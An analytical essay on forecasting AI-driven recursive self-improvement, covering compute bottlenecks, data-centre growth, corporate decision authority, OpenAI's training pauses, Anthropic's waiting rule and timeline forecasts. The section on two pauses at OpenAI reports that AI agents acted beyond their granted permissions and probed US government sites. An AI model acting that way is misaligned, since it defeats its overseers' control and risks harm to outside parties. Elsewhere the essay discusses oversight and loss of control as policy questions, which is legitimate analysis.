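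No better estimate seems to have appeared since. More than a year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cited only this study for an estimate and called its findings inconclusive. Cotra and Tadepalli, in their dispute over Anthropic's acceleration, both used formulas that assume an elasticity of 1. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to make progress.

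The economics paper suggests giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but doubling the inputs reveals very little about the elasticity of substitution between them. With equal weights and compute held fixed, twice the labour would raise output by a factor of 1.33 if the elasticity were 0.5, 1.41 if it were 1, and 1.47 if it were 2.58, and managers could not judge such small differences. Ten times the labour would raise output by factors of 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6, so a useful experiment would have to change the inputs by far more than a factor of two.

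### Making experiments cheaper

People who doubt that compute will be a serious bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer and smaller tests, because they can discard weak ideas before testing them and predict from a small trial how a method will perform at full size. If a test at a thousandth of the full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests.

A single gain of this kind raises the limit on output but does not remove it. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 2.3-fold saving in computing time that Jaffe and Sherburn measured would raise the limit from 2 to 4.6 if it applied to every experiment. Whitfill and Wu likewise find that a fixed advantage from small tests does not affect whether an explosion occurs. To affect that, the tests would have to need less and less computing power over time.

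Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. Forethought points out that this has happened in the past, and argues that it could let progress keep accelerating on fixed hardware. If each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, research effort also doubles, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1.

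Efficiency gains let a company run more tests on the same chips if the tests use models only as capable as today's, because those tests need less compute every year. But if useful tests have to keep up with the newest models, and the company uses its efficiency gains to make those models more capable, each full-size test takes as much compute as before and the company can't run any more of them. So fixed chips might allow a loop that keeps reducing the compute needed for AI at today's level, but not one that makes AI much more capable. Some techniques, such as changes to fine-tuning or to the software around a model, avoid this problem because researchers can test them on a finished model.

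### Slower loops with more room to grow

If software alone is too weak, AI could also help by improving chips and building more of them. In their Forethought report on the three loops, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate how strong each one is and how far it could go:

| Loop | Main delay | Doublings of output per doubling of input | Chance of accelerating by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
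|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months, to train a model | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | many months, to adapt factories and make chips | about 5 | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | years, to build factories | 1 or more | 80% | 10⁵ times |

They call the numbers very rough. The 1.2 comes from a Forethought model that keeps experiment compute fixed while AI labour grows. The 5 covers everything that goes into hardware research and would be lower if it covered only thinking. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, provided raw materials don't run short. They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together and 90% for all three, leaving aside regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

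Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill base their limit for software on a comparison with people. They suppose that training an AI system to the level of a top human expert would at first take 10²⁹ operations, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a 100,000-fold gain, and they guess that a further gain of ten million times might be possible. For chips, they expect about a hundredfold gain from present technology and a millionfold gain near Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use. They base their limit for production on energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's energy would raise that limit a billionfold.

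Limits this distant don't help much in forecasting the next few years. Even if software efficiency tripled every year, it would take about 25 years to improve by a factor of 10¹². The limits do affect how fast progress could eventually become, because more room for improvement leaves more time to accelerate. By one estimate, effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, could conceivably double every day or so, compared with about every three months in recent years. The argument for such fast chip production is an analogy with fruit flies, which can double their number, brains included, in days. If builders can't put up factories nearly that fast, Ord's minimum generation time determines the pace.

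The delays could also make an explosion uneven. In one of the report's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and progress speeds up again only after better chips and new factories arrive. A forecaster would predict later advances far too early by extrapolating from the first burst, or far too late by extrapolating from the pause.

### How fast the hardware is growing

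The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Growth is much less steady for individual suppliers. The overall rate is equivalent to about 26% a quarter, but the computing power of the chips Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

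The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 4.6-fold figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as described in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

If AI labour grew with agent capacity and experiments grew with computing capacity, research output would have risen 3.5-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between them, and 3.3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity hardly matters while chips are this plentiful, so recent growth is little help in estimating it. It would matter a great deal if the supply of chips stopped growing while AI labour kept growing.

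A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so leading companies can still expand by outbidding other users. A company with a tenth of the world's AI chips could in principle increase its compute tenfold even if chip production stopped.

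The total supply of AI chips depends on a chain of specialised manufacturers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), production grows only as fast as the slowest part of this chain. Nearly all leading chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC, which relies on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Epoch AI reports that the slowest parts in 2025 were fast memory and advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory. More AI labour for chip design would have done little to relieve either shortage.

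Electricity is another constraint. Leading chips do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, so if new computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the power it needs still grows about 1.8-fold. Money may eventually run short too. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, twice its share before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Five more doublings would take that share to 45%.

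### How long building takes

According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first as of November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

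Power supplies usually take longer than the buildings that need them. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* gives typical times for several kinds of power project:

| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Largest data centres | under 2 years |
| Chip factories | years |
| Solar, wind or battery projects | about 5 years |
| Gas turbines ordered now | delivery in the early 2030s |
| Transmission lines | about 10 years |

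Companies with enough money can get round some of these delays. When an Ohio utility paused new connections for data centres, Meta got approval for a 400-megawatt gas plant beside its Prometheus site, then raised the planned capacity to 700 megawatts. But local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A forecast based on typical building times can therefore predict too little new capacity or too much.

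### What outsiders can see coming

Large building projects are hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and permits. It describes construction as an early, concrete sign of how quickly the capacity to develop AI is growing. In June 2026, it expected the largest site to have the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026 and another site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If further progress depended on such sites, forecasters would have more than a year's notice of roughly how much hardware the leading companies could use.

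A loop that ran on installed chips would give no such warning. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would be a 4,096-fold increase, but it changed how the company does research much faster than any building project could. A company could also move chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research. Raising the share used for research from a tenth to half would let it run five times as many of these systems without any new chips.

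Steady growth in computing capacity also means that a later software explosion would start with more of it. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and AI takes over software research two years later than expected, it will start with nearly seven times as much. The delay would give people longer to prepare, but the first months might be more abrupt.

How much a forecaster can learn from watching construction depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which nobody has measured. If the two have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, research output can never be more than twice what the same experiment compute would support with matching labour. Knowing how much compute a company used for experiments would then put a fairly tight limit on its pace, apart from gains in the efficiency of the experiments themselves. At an elasticity of 0.83 the limit would be 32 times,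 too loose to be much use, and at 1 or above there would be no limit.

Figures on chips and buildings don't show how much compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI notes that the same data centre may test, train and run models, and that power capacity is the most electricity a site can draw, which may be well above what it uses. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle's 10% lead over Colossus 2 could easily be an error. The tracked sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. Even complete coverage would leave out software efficiency, which can double what a site accomplishes without any change visible from above.

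## Who has the authority to put changes into effect

Chips speed up AI research only if someone assigns them to it. The authority to make such decisions is separate from technical ability, since a manager who could not have designed a better training method can still approve or reject it.

### The decisions the loop needs

Companies differ in their details, but the leading American developers divide authority roughly like this:

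| Decision | Who makes it now | What a company can delegate to AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Merging code | Engineers, with AI reviewers | Writing, checking and routine approval |
| Assigning compute | Research managers | Spending within a budget |
| Starting a large training run | Senior management | Preparing and monitoring the run |
| Putting a successor into use | Senior management, sometimes with a government | Testing, and use within agreed limits |
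| Signing contracts for equipment | Company officers | Comparing offers and placing routine orders |

Delegation has gone furthest with code. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. An automated reviewer, also based on Claude, reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers still direct and review the work, but human review has become a bottleneck. If reviewing code took a tenth of an engineer's time in 2024, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take four-fifths. Unless the company hires more reviewers, it has to merge less code or have people check a smaller share of it.

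A company can easily give AI agents control over a small amount of compute. In one Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. They used about $18,000 of compute, less than a five-hundred-thousandth of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do, whereas two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

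Senior people still make the larger decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

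Whether staff can use a successor model and whether customers can use it are separate decisions. In June 2026 the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In September the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Neither decision necessarily slows a self-improvement loop, since an unreleased model can still help build the next one. Someone who watched only public releases could mistake a change in release policy for a change in the pace of research.

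### Contracts without a human signature

AI systems can't own chips or make contracts in their own name, because no major legal system treats them as legal persons. They depend on a person or a company to buy the equipment they run on.

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, automated programs can form a binding contract between the parties that use them even if no human reviewed the terms. A company could therefore authorise an AI system to order chips and would have to pay for what the system ordered. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law also lets someone set up a company that has no owners and must follow an AI system's decisions, though other scholars dispute this. In either case, the company would legally own what the system bought, and a court could freeze the company's assets.

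So the law ensures that someone is responsible for each purchase, but not that anyone has thought about it. This responsibility matters most for large purchases, because the lenders, utilities and chipmakers behind a new data centre will want to know who they are dealing with, but a software loop that runs on chips the company already has needs no new contract.

### How much work people have handed over

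GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that, by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

GovAI's summary does not define high-level supervision, but it probably means that a person sets the goal and judges the result, while the AI system chooses the method and carries it out. This matches Anthropic's account of its engineering work, in which people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. On this reading, a researcher who reads a report at the end of the day gives high-level supervision, and one who approves each experiment supervises more closely.

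Other data suggest a similar division of labour. Anthropic classified the decisions in sessions with its coding agent and found that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a survey of Anthropic's own staff, most said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work. Full delegation meant that the work needed no checking, a stricter condition than high-level supervision, so the survey answers and the 26% shouldn't be treated as parts of the same trend.

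Two data points also fit very different forecasts. If the share rises by another 25 points in the next five months, it will reach 51%. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, the ratio of converted to unconverted work will grow by a constant factor. That ratio rose 35-fold, from 1:99 to 26:74, and another such rise would take the share to 92%. The share could also stall at 30% because the remaining work is harder to hand over.

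Even 92% would only measure how much work was delegated. A person who can cancel a project still has authority over it even if AI does everything else, but that authority is of little use if the person can't tell whether the project should go ahead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) define oversight in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They point out that a company with enough staff and tools for oversight may still forgo it to save money.

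They suggest that companies track how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, keep lists of what each AI system may do, and re-examine past work for errors that reviewers missed. Such records would be much better evidence about authority than the 26%. A permission list, for example, would show whether an agent may start a training run or only propose one.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

People can still interrupt the loop. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after incidents in which AI systems acted beyond the permissions people had given them. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. Condon described the decision as new on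 26 September, so outsiders seem to have learned of the pause several days after it began.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current arrangements. A model goes from research to internal use to external release, with a review before each move. During research, a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide to give the order, which may be much longer.

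It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. The earlier one lasted two weeks and was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). An unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and the Preparedness Framework committed OpenAI to pausing at that level. This is some evidence that a written policy can bind the company that wrote it. But OpenAI was already rewriting the framework when it disclosed the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A company that can rewrite its rules can also loosen them.

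Two pauses are too few to establish how OpenAI would behave under heavier pressure. A company that halted after only a quarter of serious incidents would have about a 6% chance of halting after both of the first two. The public record is probably also biased, because pauses are more likely to make news than decisions to carry on. Both pauses were short compared with the roughly three months that a round of the software loop takes, and by September the head of OpenAI's main rival was also calling for a slowdown. OpenAI would face a harder test if a pause were likely to make it lose its position permanently.

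Other companies have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before safeguards are ready, but notes that the policies differ. Companies also differ on when a pause is needed. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one.

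### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold specifically for self-improvement. In the 2025 versions, a model reached it if it could cause "dramatic acceleration", meaning that two years of progress at the average rate from 2018 to 2024 would take one year. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year. Reaching it called for stronger security but did not automatically stop development.

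Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. By November, METR was estimating that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A threshold near the current pace is difficult to apply because reasonable measures of the pace fall on different sides of it.

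Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, although saying yes would have negative consequences for the company. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR could publish its disagreement but could not overrule the company.

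### A compulsory wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes that a company that has trained a model with significantly greater capabilities should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. The rule would not require measuring acceleration, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version and has separately delayed its next pretraining run from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

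The wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken only *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days:

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
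|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule would therefore hardly affect gradual progress, and would slow the loop most when each model was a big advance on the last. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, estimates that 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, assuming that six more generations of models remain and that all progress stops during each wait.

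A compulsory wait would help forecasters more than these delays suggest, because it would set a minimum time for each round of any improvement loop that requires a new frontier model. A 60-day wait would limit such a loop to six rounds a year, and a 14-day wait would limit it to 26. A wait would not cover faster loops, such as an existing model rewriting its own supporting software. A company might also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as significantly more capable.

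The longer wait is still only a proposal. American AI legislation has largely stalled, although that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Capability, power and competition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can stay in control of even highly capable AI systems. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A more capable system need not be more powerful, because people decide what it can access and which of its actions need approval. They expect a growing share of human work to be specifying tasks for AI and overseeing the results. They also doubt that companies gain by deploying AI they can't control. Among self-driving car companies, for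 example, Waymo outlasted competitors with worse safety records.

This argument is most convincing where mistakes have serious consequences for the company that makes them. A car company can lose its licence after a crash on a public road, while a failed AI experiment usually wastes only some compute. An AI company also builds the system, approves its work and profits from the extra speed, often with no customer or regulator involved. It therefore has fewer reasons than a car company to keep a person in charge of each step.

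Competition gives a company a reason to skip human approval, and this reason gets stronger as AI speeds up experiments. Suppose each experiment takes five days and approval takes another two. A company that waits for approval can complete 52 rounds a year, while a rival that skips it can complete 73, or 1.4 times as many. If AI cuts each experiment to one day and approval still takes two, the company can complete 122 rounds and the rival 365, or three times as many.

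The 14-day wait may be an example of such pressure. It is much shorter than Amodei recommends, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to the need to balance safety against investors' demands and a high-stakes race. Häggström objects that a company that may be on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would mainly change which company leads. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. But training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

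Competition can also make companies more cautious. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies become much more interested in adopting it. This effect is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to keep a company requiring human approval once that makes it three times slower than its rivals.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that power does not follow automatically from capability. But people can lose control of AI research even if no AI system seizes power. A company can give control away by approving changes faster than its staff can understand them.

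### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion could affect what they predict, because the people who can approve or halt the next step may read them, whereas Fermi's calculations had no effect on the uranium in the pile. Amodei makes a related point about the dangers of AI. He rejects the comparison to dice with a fixed probability of disaster because people's choices change the odds.

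Suppose the chance of an explosion within five years is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making the forecast wrong. A forecast of 40% would be correct, because 60 − ½ × 40 = 40. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a public forecast can account for its own effects in this way if people's response varies smoothly with the forecast and the forecaster knows what that response will be.

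A forecast can also make the event it predicts more likely, for instance by convincing rival companies that they have to hurry. If the chance starts at 20% and each percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point, the correct forecast is 20/(1 − 0.5), or 40%. If each point adds 0.7, it is 67%. This is the loop gain formula again, and it is just as sensitive to small errors when the response is strong.

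Thresholds for action can make a correct public forecast impossible. Suppose governments would halt AI research if the published forecast reached 50%, and the true chance would be 10% with a halt and 80% without one. Any forecast of 50% or more would trigger the halt and be much too high, while any lower forecast would not trigger it and would be much too low. Company policies that require action at a set level of risk create a milder version of this problem, since a warning that the level is near may change what the company does next.

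Nobody knows how strongly decision-makers respond to forecasts, or in which direction. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait in the same month that METR published its estimate of the company's acceleration, but Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, so the estimate may have made little difference. That same month, after agreeing with China's president to share information on AI dangers, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reports.

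Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem. A forecaster can give one date if companies keep approving changes as they do now, and another if a 60-day wait becomes law. Both forecasts can be sound however readers react, but someone who wants a single date still has to guess which rule will apply.

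## Forecasts, surveys and their record

Many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked because their dates have passed. Forecasters have predicted test scores a year ahead fairly well, but they have done badly on some abilities that the tests did not capture. There is much less evidence for checking forecasts about the self-improvement loop itself. The best outside estimate of the loop's strength, from METR, covers one company and about one year, and it surprised even the people who expected an intelligence explosion soonest.

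### Interviews with AI researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, whether companies would release models that could do AI research, and what governments should do.

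Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mostly because it would speed up all the other risks. Seventeen described a similar route, in which models become very good at coding, then take on pieces of research, then run whole projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, although 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn's later results suggest that choosing experiments, at least, was less of an obstacle than many of the 25 thought.

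Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated research, while academics were more divided and several expected that it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, but one academic said that raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the gap to having seen objections proved wrong first-hand. Sceptics replied that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies also want to impress investors. Either explanation would produce the same divide, so the interviews can't show which is right.

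Of the 20 respondents who gave a clear answer about release, ten expected companies to keep such models for internal use and four expected them to sell access. The paper's abstract counts 17 of 25 as expecting more internal use, so the result depends on how mixed answers are classified. If companies do keep these models internal, outside forecasters will have the least data when the self-improvement loop is strongest.

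One interviewed researcher assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months and thought it might need five more doublings to reach 40 hours, which implies a date in spring 2027. METR's latest figures, a time horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, imply January 2027. Extrapolating a constant doubling time did well here, although the comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks since the forecast.

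### The large surveys

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues have run much larger surveys of researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. Their best-known question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the even-chance date was 2116. Machines that can do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference comes from the wording of the questions.

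In the December 2024 round, more than 1,000 respondents gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI solved one in September 2026. A panel with more practice at forecasting also expected this to take longer than it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

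Publishing on AI evidently doesn't make someone good at predicting when AI will reach milestones. The surveys are more useful as a record of how opinion has shifted. Between 2022 and 2023, for example, respondents' forecasts moved 13 years earlier.

### The warning from 22 researchers

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published the paper on automated AI research that GovAI summarises. They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), they all wrote in a personal capacity.

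Their main claim is that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion. They say "preliminary evidence" suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. Stan reports that they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also estimate that, once AI reaches expert level, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. But if experiments are a tight enough bottleneck, even unlimited researchers would only double the pace.

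*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the researchers consider an explosion far from certain. They list shortages of compute, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could prevent one. The mid-2028 date is the part that later readers can check, because a claim that something *could* happen is hard to refute.

They ask governments for three things:

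- **Visibility.** Governments should place auditors inside the leading companies and make the companies report how much research AI does, how fast models improve, how they divide research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.
- **Control.** Governments should set safety requirements for further development and a speed limit on capabilities, and build the option to shut down dangerous experiments. They should also prepare international agreements to slow down, with ways to verify them.
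- **Preparation.** Governments should plan for AI-driven cyberattacks, biological attacks, job losses and loss of control, and help citizens and institutions to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The reports on spending would help forecasters most, because estimates of the self-improvement loop's strength depend heavily on the share of spending that goes to running AI, which is unpublished.

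### How one model turns inputs into dates

The AI Futures Project publishes the most detailed forecasts. Its model tracks effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) gives the example of an AI model that uses twice the compute, with algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, which counts as a fourfold increase. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute AI needs to reach a milestone, then simulate how quickly companies will reach that amount, including the help they get from AI along the way. Each run uses different values for the uncertain inputs, so the result is a spread of dates.

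The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe three ways to forecast when it will arrive, based on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up coding. They prefer the third. In a simple version of it, AI makes engineers *u* times as fast, and they assume that the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals until *u* reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central inputs are a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. With these inputs, *u* − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

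The other rows change one input at a time, using figures that the forecasters also discuss:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra | Speed-up needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's measured range) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 20 | November 2027 |
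| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The speed-up needed is the hardest input to define, but it barely affects the forecast date. The date depends far more on how much AI speeds up engineers today, which someone could measure.

Each forecaster then weights the three methods and adjusts the result. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90% confidence dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, respectively. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 around the start of the year to mid-2028 by April, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

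### The 2025 scenario and the latest update

The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The writers have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. The median can be later than the most likely year because the forecasts have a long tail of later dates. For example, if the chances are 20% for 2027, 15% for each of the next two years and less for every year after that, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2029.

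By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Some events were ahead of it. Todd points out that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

METR's assessment then changed the group's view within days. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The scenario didn't reach that level until five months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts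 at virtually everything before 2028.

Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. To update the forecast, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In those histories, the median arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simple extrapolations mostly gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

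A surprise of this size may mean the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose the true chance of such a speed-up was 4% beforehand, and that METR would report one 60% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. After the report, the chance that it is real is only 20%. The forecasters have other evidence, and a 4% estimate from a model they already distrusted deserves less weight than this calculation gives it. But keeping only the histories that match the figure assumes the figure is right, and METR itself would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3.

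### What each forecast is dating

Forecasts that seem to conflict are often about different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several things people call "timelines", including the time until AI has some ability, until it changes the physical world, until people can no longer alter the outcome, and until AI is visibly in charge.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind about the speed of AI progress during 2026. When Ryan Greenblatt appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he had long doubted that AI would advance very quickly after reaching human level, because of limits on compute and expert data. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

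Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of important open problems without showing much ability to ask new questions or invent new theories. This matters to mathematicians, who value theories, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a training method works. AI's present strengths should therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. The analogy is weakest on the compute needed to check results, since checking a proof often takes little, while testing a training method at full size can take a huge amount.

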